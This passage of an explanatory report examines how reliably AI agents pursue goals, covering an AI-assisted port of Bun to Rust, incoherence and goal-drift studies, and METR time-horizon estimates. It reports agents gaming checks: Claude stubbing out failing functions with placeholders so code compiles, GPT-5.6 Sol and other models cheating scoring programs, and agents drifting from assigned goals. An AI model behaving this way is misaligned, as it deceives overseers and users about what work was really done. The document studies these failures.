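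He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in one language should map to the other, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Then up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once in small groups. In each group, one instance wrote the code, two looked for faults and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the writer's reasoning, so the reasoning could not bias them in the code's favor.

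None of the code worked at first. Sorting it into separate parts revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which became the agents' next tasks. The agents then had to make the new program pass Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. By 14 May the program passed the tests on all six platforms that Bun supports.

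Two minutes into the full run, instances of Claude started undoing each other's work with version-control commands, and Sumner had to ban those commands. Later, when he asked for every part to compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. This resembles the researcher agent's paper on why no detector could exist, since both agents followed the wording of an instruction but not its purpose. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

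Several conditions made this possible, and few jobs meet all of them. The old program already defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide what a good result would look like. The developers had written the tests in TypeScript, a language related to JavaScript, so they could use the same tests to check both versions. The compiler and the tests checked the code at every stage, with little effort and no room for dispute. The research agents' reviewers rejected their papers, but the agents could respond to a bad review by adding a caveat, which would not make a failing test pass. The run with GPT-5.6 Sol also had a loop and a reviewer, but no tests and no finished example to copy.

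Sumner's method also makes the port weaker evidence of coherent goal pursuit than its 11-day length suggests. Each instance of Claude received a narrow job, such as fixing the errors in one part of the program, while the written guide, the loops and Sumner himself coordinated the project. Under Anthropic's definitions, the port is closer to a workflow than to an agent directing its own steps, even though Claude wrote the loops at Sumner's request. The port does show that a system can complete a very long task without any one model run having a long-lasting goal.

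Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model. The result has had some outside checking. In July 2026, Willison (2026) confirmed that the Rust version was already running inside Claude Code on apparently millions of devices, although Bun's developers had so far released it to other users only in test builds.

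## Do agents fail because they pursue the wrong goal or because they hold none steadily?

The log of a single failed run is rarely enough to determine why the agent failed. Repeating the task can help, because an agent with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while an agent with no steady goal should fail in different ways. One group of researchers has based a measure of error on this idea. Others have tested more directly whether a model uses the abilities it has, and whether it keeps a goal over a long run.

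### Two ways to miss a target

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and an agent answers 7 in all four of its runs. A second agent answers 7, 13, 7 and 13. Every answer from both agents is off by 3, so both have a mean squared error of 9. But the first agent's average answer is 7, while the second agent's average is 10, which is exactly right. Statisticians separate the two cases by splitting the error into two parts:

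mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the target. Variance is the average squared distance between each answer and the agent's own average. The first agent has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, and the second has no bias and a variance of 9. Most real cases combine the two. An agent that answers 7, 7, 7 and 13 also has a mean squared error of 9, but its average is 8.5, so its squared bias is 2.25 and its variance is 6.75.

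Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The three agents score 0, 1 and 0.75. For a whole test, the researchers add up the variance and the error over all the questions before dividing.

The two kinds of error need different remedies. Averaging many runs of the second agent gives 10, but averaging many runs of the first still gives 7. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini model, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Averaging suits questions better than actions because actions are often irreversible.

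The split between bias and variance also bears on the claim that today's agents pursue goals weakly. The researchers interpret bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, and variance as behaviour that doesn't further any objective. If agents' failures are mostly variance, they might come from an unsteady aim, as that claim requires.

If an agent either passes or fails a task and succeeds with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is therefore p. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every kind of refund has an incoherence of 0.8. One that always handles eight kinds of refund out of ten and always fails the other two has an incoherence of 0. The Princeton team's outcome consistency also distinguishes these two agents, but it gives success rates of 10% and 90% the same score,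 while incoherence gives 0.1 and 0.9.

### Longer runs and more scattered errors

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. They also fixed faults in real software projects, where unit tests checked whether the code worked, and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to disconnection. The researchers collected about 30 answers to each question. On the science and general-knowledge questions, they asked the leading models to give each option a probability, so that a model could express doubt without switching answers.

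Across all these tasks and models, incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Long reasoning is partly a sign of a hard question, so the researchers also split runs on the same question at the median length. The longer half was much more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. The failures in the longer runs were therefore spread over many questions that the model sometimes got right, rather than concentrated in a few that it always got wrong.

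By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that larger budgets help models notice and correct their own mistakes, but the companies do not publish how the budgets work.

Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger versions of Qwen3 were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions they were equally incoherent or slightly more so, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but on hard questions variance fell more slowly than bias.

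The researchers also trained very small models, of at most about five million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger models reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to carry out a long sequence of steps. However, each model always gave its most likely output in this experiment, so the variance came from the 4,096 different starting points and not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

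Their last piece of evidence is a survey from 2023. Five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked the same 60 by how well a single set of goals explains their behaviour. The entities that the first group thought more intelligent tended to be those that the second group thought less coherent. This is better evidence about people's impressions than about AI systems. A large company may look incoherent because it pursues many goals at once, which doesn't mean it pursues them weakly.

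Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They do not conclude that advanced AI would be safe, and they want more research on reward hacking, where a system scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

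### Does variance in answers measure variance in goals?

Critics objected that the word "incoherence" suggests much more than the formula measures. The researchers partly agreed. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the ICLR listing uses "incoherence", but a later text uses "error-incoherence". In the revised summary, the researchers also stress that the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur.

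If each request is scored as pass or fail, a refund agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time on every request has an incoherence of 0.999, while an agent that fails every request has an incoherence of 0. Yet no shop owner would call the first agent erratic, and it would be odd to say that the second steadily pursues some other goal.

Longer runs have more scattered errors, which is a real finding about how failures are distributed. Another objection is that this finding is trivial, because models naturally make more random mistakes on harder tasks, so the share of error due to variance (incoherence) would have to rise. But on a pass-or-fail test, making the task harder lowers the chance of passing, p, and so lowers incoherence if the difficulty is spread evenly. It is doubtful, though, that scattered errors show scattered goals.

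An agent that answers 7, 13, 7 and 13 when the target is 10 is right on average, as one would expect if it aimed at 10 every time but did so imprecisely. High variance is therefore compatible with a constant goal and poor skill. The researchers describe their small models this way, as having learned the right objective but executed it badly. High variance might also come from an agent with no goal at all, and the score does not distinguish the two cases.

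Some variation serves a goal. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player's moves vary from game to game. An agent that bargains with suppliers may do better if they cannot predict its offers.

Bias is just as ambiguous. If the correct answer is 10, an agent may give 7 every time because it wants 7, or because its measuring tool reads 3 too low. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misaligned goals, but the Princeton agents that had no way to open spreadsheets would score as purely biased on questions that required them.

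The measure also compares separate runs, and a goal can be steady within each run but differ between them. An agent that competently pursued one aim all Monday and another all Tuesday would have a high incoherence score. A defender of the paper could reply that such an agent is less dangerous than one with a fixed aim, since its copies would not work towards the same end. That seems right, but it is less reassuring if one run is long enough to do serious damage.

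Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a system that moves from one state to the next, and only a vanishingly small fraction of all such systems act as optimisers of a fixed objective. Critics replied that only a vanishingly small fraction write grammatical English, too. Developers train systems rather than picking them at random, and they now put a lot of effort into training agents to complete long tasks.

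The researchers acknowledge that they can measure bias only where there is a correct answer, so they chose tasks on which they believe the training objective matched what people wanted. They worry that if developers train a system on a badly chosen objective, bias would come to dominate as models improve, because the other two sources of error, variance and departure from the training objective, would shrink towards zero. A refund agent that learned to maximise customer ratings would then give away money more and more consistently. So even if the paper's measurements are right, it only weakly supports the risk claim, that danger from AI systems' own goals is remote.

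### Abilities left unused

Everitt and colleagues measured goal-directedness, meaning how fully a model uses its abilities, in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks without being told their heights. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so a careful model would measure each block several times. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors there to calculate how tall a tower it could have built if it had measured as carefully in the tower task.

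Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. The amount of text in the model's context did not explain the drop. This is the kind of failure needed to support the claim that AI agency is weak, because the models had the skill and did not use it.

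The pattern did not hold in every task. In another task, the models had to arrange blocks into two towers of nearly equal height while the software replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to what their abilities allowed, so they were both unreliable and highly goal-directed. In a separate test, GPT-4o built a specified set of towers almost perfectly, but it did no better than the others when it also had to plan the towers, so its goal-directedness was lower.

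The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities would support.

The researchers queried these models in March and April 2025, and companies have since released several generations of stronger ones. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. They acknowledge that a model can look half-hearted about the goal in its instructions because training gave it other goals, such as keeping its output short. If so, the missing measurements result from conflicting goals, not a lack of goals. People make the same trade-off when they stop checking work because it is overdue.

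In a 2026 follow-up, Arghal and colleagues studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to run. The model had to steer towards a target square in grid puzzles. It made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 attempts.

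The agent was more easily distracted than confused. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key about two thirds of the time. An agent pursuing only the target would have had no reason to prefer that route.

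The researchers then trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the target, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Some of its wrong turns are therefore probably weak evidence about its goal, since a model that steers sensibly by an inaccurate map makes errors of skill. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probes recovered more about the next step and less about the longer plan. The study covers one small model in a very simple world. Arghal and colleagues report that leading models did poorly in grids they could see only in part. The study left out such grids because it was too hard to tell whether a model lacked the skill or the goal.

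### Keeping a goal under pressure

An agent can use its abilities fully and still end up serving a different goal from the one it started with. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions are either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and no stock serves both goals. Over the following quarters it receives news of more successful competitors and emails from unhappy clients, all favouring the other goal, but no order to change course.

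The main drift score compares an agent's behavior under pressure with the same agent's behavior without it. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into stocks that fit its goal without pressure, and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2.

All four models drifted, and how much they drifted depended heavily on their instructions. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Adding that profit was the "one and only goal" reduced drift sharply. The messages most effective at causing drift appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example by explaining how a change would benefit pension funds. An agent that gives way to such an appeal may be steadily following a goal from its training. Similarly, the shop agent in Anthropic's office kept granting discounts to whoever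 asked.

In a harder version, the agent has to make profits until the fund reaches a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. The agents drifted more by failing to sell the polluting stocks they already held than by buying new ones.

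Arike and colleagues tested whether the length of the history caused the drift. Replacing the profit-making phase with filler text of the same length produced much less drift in almost every case. Replacing the agent's own earlier replies with meaningless ones produced more. They infer that the agents were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. If they are right, a good score can also mislead, because an agent that buys the right stocks for 30 quarters may be holding on to its goal or only repeating itself. The two lead to different behaviour only when the goal requires the agent to do something new.

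All four models date from 2024, and the results now serve mainly as a baseline. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the original kind of pressure, none drifted over 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations.

Models did worse when they took over from a weaker agent. The researchers let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and then handed its history to a newer model, with the original goal still in the instructions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction. Versions that reasoned at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently. In the version with a temporary goal, most models put new money into the right stocks but left the old holdings alone. After a long temporary phase,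 only GPT-5.1 reliably corrected the whole portfolio. Agents at work inherit histories like this too, such as when a company upgrades the model behind a running agent. But the takeover tests used the history of a single GPT-4o mini run, and each model continued it only ten times.

One of their experiments shows how hard it is to say which behaviour counts as strong agency. The researchers changed the agent's instructions from profit to emissions halfway through. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept seeking profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The researchers count the switch as success. But people fear that a strongly goal-directed system would keep pursuing an old goal after its owner had changed it, so persistence could be a sign of strong agency, unless the model failed to notice the new instruction. The same ambiguity affects their second simulation,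 in which an emergency-room agent must put insured patients first and would score as drifting if it gave in to messages and deaths that push it to treat the sickest.

Menon and colleagues also think that agents' inability to stick to a goal over long periods currently limits the risk of sustained deception, and that agents without this weakness might be harder to correct. If they are right, reducing drift would weaken one reason for thinking that danger from agents is remote.

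*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists inherited drift among the remaining problems and says that agents can't maintain and pursue goals autonomously over extended interactions. The claim about maintaining goals is too strong if it covers goals that people assign, because the best agents in Andon Labs' simulated vending business pursued one such goal for thousands of messages. It is more plausible if it means that agents don't set their own goals, since these agents still depend on someone's instructions.

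### One success rate, three verdicts

The three measures can give completely different results for the same record of failures. For example, three refund agents might each settle 60 of 100 requests correctly, where random action would settle 10. The drift column shows how far each agent has drifted from its assigned goal by the end of the run.

| Refund agent | Incoherence | Goal-directedness | Drift |
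|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 60% chance of success on every request, which is the limit of its abilities | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Settles the same 60 requests in every run, but could settle 90 if it always checked the order | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Could settle all 100, but in every run starts handing out store credit after the first 60 | 0 | 0.56 | 1 |

The first agent is the least steady of the three on the incoherence measure, but it is the only one that does everything it can to reach its goal on Everitt and colleagues' measure. The second agent's failures are perfectly systematic, which suggests the wrong goal under the interpretation in *The Hot Mess of AI*, but the agent only skips a check. The third agent has in fact changed its goal, and the incoherence measure cannot distinguish it from the second.

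The published findings on reasoning also seem to conflict, but they are compatible. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors were more scattered when the models reasoned for longer, while Menon and colleagues found that models that reason before acting usually resisted drift better. A model that reasons for an unusually long time on one run may be struggling, even if the ability to reason helps it overall. The small benefit from larger reasoning budgets fits this explanation.

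The scores are harder to compare because the studies used different models. Everitt and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, and Menon and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since released stronger models than any of these.

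## How quickly is reliability improving?

Records of agents' failures go out of date quickly because companies keep replacing the models. People who expect the sceptics' evidence to be outdated soon usually cite METR, a research non-profit that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Its estimates have doubled every few months, while the Princeton team's reliability scores rose by only five or ten points in about two years. These results are compatible because METR measures how often agents succeed, while the Princeton team tries to measure reliability separately from success rate.

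### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check each result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length.

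The current set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. For 29% of them METR had no usable times from people and relied on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. An agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and METR then fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

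p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. METR reads both horizons off the same curve, so odd results at one end of the curve can shift both. It does not look for tasks on which the agent succeeds exactly 80% of the time.

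In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes a test in which a researcher edited Opus 4.6's results as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and these failures make the fitted curve shallower, which can lengthen the 50% horizon, the headline number.

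### The 50% and 80% horizons side by side

The technology site Metavert collected both horizons from METR's data file on 6 October 2026. The last column divides one by the other.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10% |
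| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 18% |

Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a day and a half, and four times in five on tasks that take about an hour. These task lengths are its 50% and 80% horizons. Its 50% horizon was more than twice that of Opus 4.5, but the 80% horizon stayed between 49 and 90 minutes among the models released between November and March. Most of the gain in the 80% horizon came with Mythos.

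The estimates are too uncertain to rank neighbouring models with much confidence. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives overlapping 95% intervals for the 80% horizons of Opus 4.6 (27 to 170 minutes) and Mythos (1.6 to 6.7 hours).

METR's note also suggests that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is somewhat narrower than it looks. Most of the reasonable alternative curves that the researcher tried lowered recent 50% horizons, and many raised the 80% ones. Timing errors also make the gap look wider. One person's time on a task is often off by a factor of two or three, and METR has probably overestimated the length of tasks that look extremely long. A rough correction for this noise lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises its 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes, which makes the 80% horizon 17% of the 50% horizon instead of 10%. METR stresses that the correction is very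 uncertain.

### How fast the horizons grow

In the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, a difference well within the margin of error. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

If the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same, and the 80% horizon reaches any given task length a fixed time after the 50% horizon does. For Mythos, whose 80% horizon is 18% of its 50% horizon, that delay is about two and a half doubling times.

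The doubling time depends on which models and tasks are included. When METR (2026) released its current tasks in January 2026, it estimated the doubling time at about 196 days across all models, on both the old and new tasks. Counting only models since 2023, it was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new. Metavert gives METR's later fit as 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158. At that pace, it would take about ten or eleven months for models to complete 80% of the time the tasks that Mythos completes half the time.

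METR's data show fast growth in the length of tasks agents can complete, but no clear sign that the 80% horizon is becoming a larger fraction of the 50% horizon. A steeper curve would be a sign that agents are becoming more reliable relative to what they can do, because it would bring the two horizons closer together. METR tested this indirectly by fitting curves without one group of tasks and predicting the results on that group. The predictions were best when every model had the same slope. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the differences in the last column of the table may be mostly noise.

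Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, replaced METR's straight-line relation between a task's difficulty for AI and the logarithm of the time it takes humans with a flexible one. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The 80% horizon was in this range for much of its recent history. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so part of the growth since then may have required little improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

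### Where the measurements run out

METR warns on its tracker that time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long, and none takes more than 30 hours, so there are too few long tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. When METR added the early version of Mythos in May 2026, it estimated the model's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

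Small groups of tasks also affect the estimates more as models approach the limit of METR's task set. Without the tasks METR has published, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few published machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

Cheating then prevented METR from giving a single figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, Sol's 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours. If METR discards those runs, the horizon is 71 hours, and R&D World gives the interval as 13 to 11,400 hours. If cheating counts as success, the horizon is over 270 hours. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust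 measurement, and it published no 80% horizon for Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

Sol was an extreme case of a wider problem. METR found on review that at least 16% of the apparent successes by models from early 2026 on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, according to Metavert's summary of its report. An agent that tricks the scoring program has not done the work, and a company that bought it because of its time horizon would discover this only after the purchase.

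As of 6 October, METR's data file had no figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release in September. The one independent estimate uses *Think Fast*, a set of tasks that measures how long a problem a model can solve without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon on these tasks between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028, so the result suggests that capability is ahead of forecasts. It does not directly measure how often Astra would finish a day's work with tools, or its 80% horizon.

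Longer tasks would fix METR's scale, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. Researchers may turn to other measures, such as AI judges' estimates of a task's difficulty. In the discussion of *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one contributor thought METR might soon be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times more productive but not whether a model's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

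### A constant chance of failure

Companies often need much more than 80% reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Anyone who wants a 99% figure has to calculate it from a model of how agents fail.

The simplest model, from Oxford researcher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where minutes are counted by how long a human would take. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of eight hours has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task but a 25% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one, even if the longer task is two eight-hour tasks in a row.

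An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. If its error rate per step halves to 2.5%, it completes a 40-step task equally often. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete at any given success rate, so on this model the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same pace, as METR found.

The horizon for any success rate p follows from one formula:

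horizon at p / 50% horizon = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80% reliability this gives 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99% it gives 0.0145, so an agent with a 12-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. The horizon would have to double about six times for agents to reach 99% reliability on tasks of a length they now complete half the time (2⁶ is 64, close to 1/0.0145). That would take three and a half to four years at Kwa and colleagues' doubling time of seven months, or about two years at four months, which is close to METR's recent fit.

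These numbers assume that every minute of human work carries the same risk, whether the agent is reading a file or designing a database. They also assume that failures are independent and that one failed part ruins the whole task, so the agent never recovers from a mistake. The risk must also be the same for all tasks in the set. Converting the ratio into a waiting time also requires horizons to keep doubling at the same rate.

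Measured ratios do not fit Ord's prediction that a model's 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 25%, which Ord thought close enough given the noise, but the ratios for the six later models range from 10% to 23%.

### Does the risk fall as the task goes on?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. The epidemiological-style analysis that persuaded him, by Gus Hamilton, used a more flexible curve, in which the chance of getting through a task of length t is

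S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale. The risk per minute is constant if k is 1, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which Hamilton wrote with Ord, concludes that agents do better on very long tasks than Ord's half-life model implies, and worse on short ones.

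If k is 0.6, high reliability is much further away. The table compares the two assumptions and converts each gap into a waiting time, assuming one doubling every four months.

| Success rate | Share of 50% horizon, constant risk | Wait | Share of 50% horizon, k = 0.6 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 7 months | 15% | 11 months |
| 90% | 15% | 11 months | 4.3% | 18 months |
| 99% | 1.4% | 2 years | 0.09% | 3.4 years |
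| 99.9% | 0.14% | 3.1 years | 0.002% | 5.2 years |

The 15% at the 80% level is close to what METR measured. That gives some support to the shallower curve, but not to its far end, where there is hardly any data. Ord points out that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the results about equally well, yet one gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the other's. He calls horizons at that level deeply uncertain.

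Suppose a company wants an agent that completes a full eight-hour day's work 99% of the time, on tasks like METR's. Getting there from Mythos's 17.4 hours would take about five more doublings, or 20 months, if the risk is constant, and nine doublings, or three years, if k is 0.6. Either period is short by the standards of organisational change, though the estimates could be badly wrong.

A shallow curve also does not prove that risk falls during a task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The risk is constant within every task. But averaged over all tasks, the agent succeeds half the time at about three hours and 80% of the time at 40 minutes, a ratio of 22%. Nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy ones, so the risk appears to fall. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao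 (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved a general version: no curve of METR's usual form, however precisely measured, can rule out a risk that rises during a task.

Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the risk of failure were constant throughout each task, succeeding on four runs would be as hard as succeeding on one run four times as long. The horizon for four successes out of four would then be a quarter of the horizon for one run, even if some tasks were much harder than others. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that found the four-run horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, on average across models. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon on one run would mean a horizon of about five hours for four successes in a row, rather than the three hours expected under constant risk.

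Zhao analysed METR's runs and found no model for which the data clearly favoured a falling risk. For five leading models on the old tasks, the data favoured a rising risk. That could mean that mistakes accumulate as a task goes on, or only that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. On the new tasks, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The work is a single-author preprint, Zhao used AI assistants for much of the mathematics, and the analysis assumes that runs of the same task fail independently. Still, it is a good reason not to treat Hamilton's k as a fact about how agents behave partway through a task.

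### Why Princeton's scores barely move

According to METR, agents fall somewhere between always completing the same tasks and completing each task some of the time. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found unanimous results in 83% of the sets of repeated runs across all the models, compared with about 60% expected from independent chance. Much of a time horizon therefore reflects which tasks an agent can do, and only some of it reflects luck.

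Princeton's consistency score counts reliable failure the same as reliable success, so it can stay flat while METR's horizons rise steeply. For example, a shop might have ten kinds of refund request, ordered from quick to slow. Last year's agent always handled the two quickest, handled the next two half the time and always failed on the other six. This year's agent always handles the seven quickest, again handles the next two half the time and always fails on the slowest.

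| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 30% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Kinds of request the shop can hand over | 2 | 7 |

METR's horizons would rise sharply between the two agents, because both the 50% and the 80% horizon depend on average success at each task length. Princeton's consistency score would stay the same, because both agents are hit-or-miss on two kinds of task. The range of unpredictable tasks has shifted to longer tasks without narrowing. METR's shared slope implies much the same thing, because it fixes the ratio between the length of tasks an agent nearly always fails and the length of tasks it nearly always completes at the same value for every model.

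Both trends can be right, and they are useful for different decisions. A shop deciding whether to give an agent a fixed list of requests should care most about the growing number it handles every time. A manager who gives the agent harder work as it improves will keep running into requests it handles only some of the time, so agents will seem as erratic as ever. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a summary of the Princeton study, reports that the three big providers cluster together, which the researchers interpret as a sign of an industry-wide limitation. The example of the ten requests suggests another explanation for at least part of this pattern, because a score designed to leave out accuracy will be slow to reflect gains that come through accuracy.

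METR's time horizons leave out much of what Princeton tests. METR does not reword its tasks or ask agents how confident they are, and it counts a failure the same whether the agent missed a formatting rule or wiped a disk. An 80% horizon of three hours therefore doesn't measure how harmful the failures are. METR's steep curve doesn't show that agents are becoming safer to leave unsupervised at the same rate.

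### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR warns against treating a horizon as the amount of a job that an agent can do. Its tasks are self-contained and well specified, so the people it times resemble new hires or freelancers who know nothing about the project. A professional who has worked on the same code for years would finish sooner, so the agent's horizon would be shorter if it were based on that person's times. Horizons also differ greatly between fields. Agents performed substantially worse when METR's researchers judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

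In METR's tests, the best models succeed well over 50% of the time on tasks of four to eight hours. But METR counts only what an agent does alone. In OpenAI's own research, people intervened in more than half of the successes on tasks of that length, so some of those might have been failures under METR's rules.

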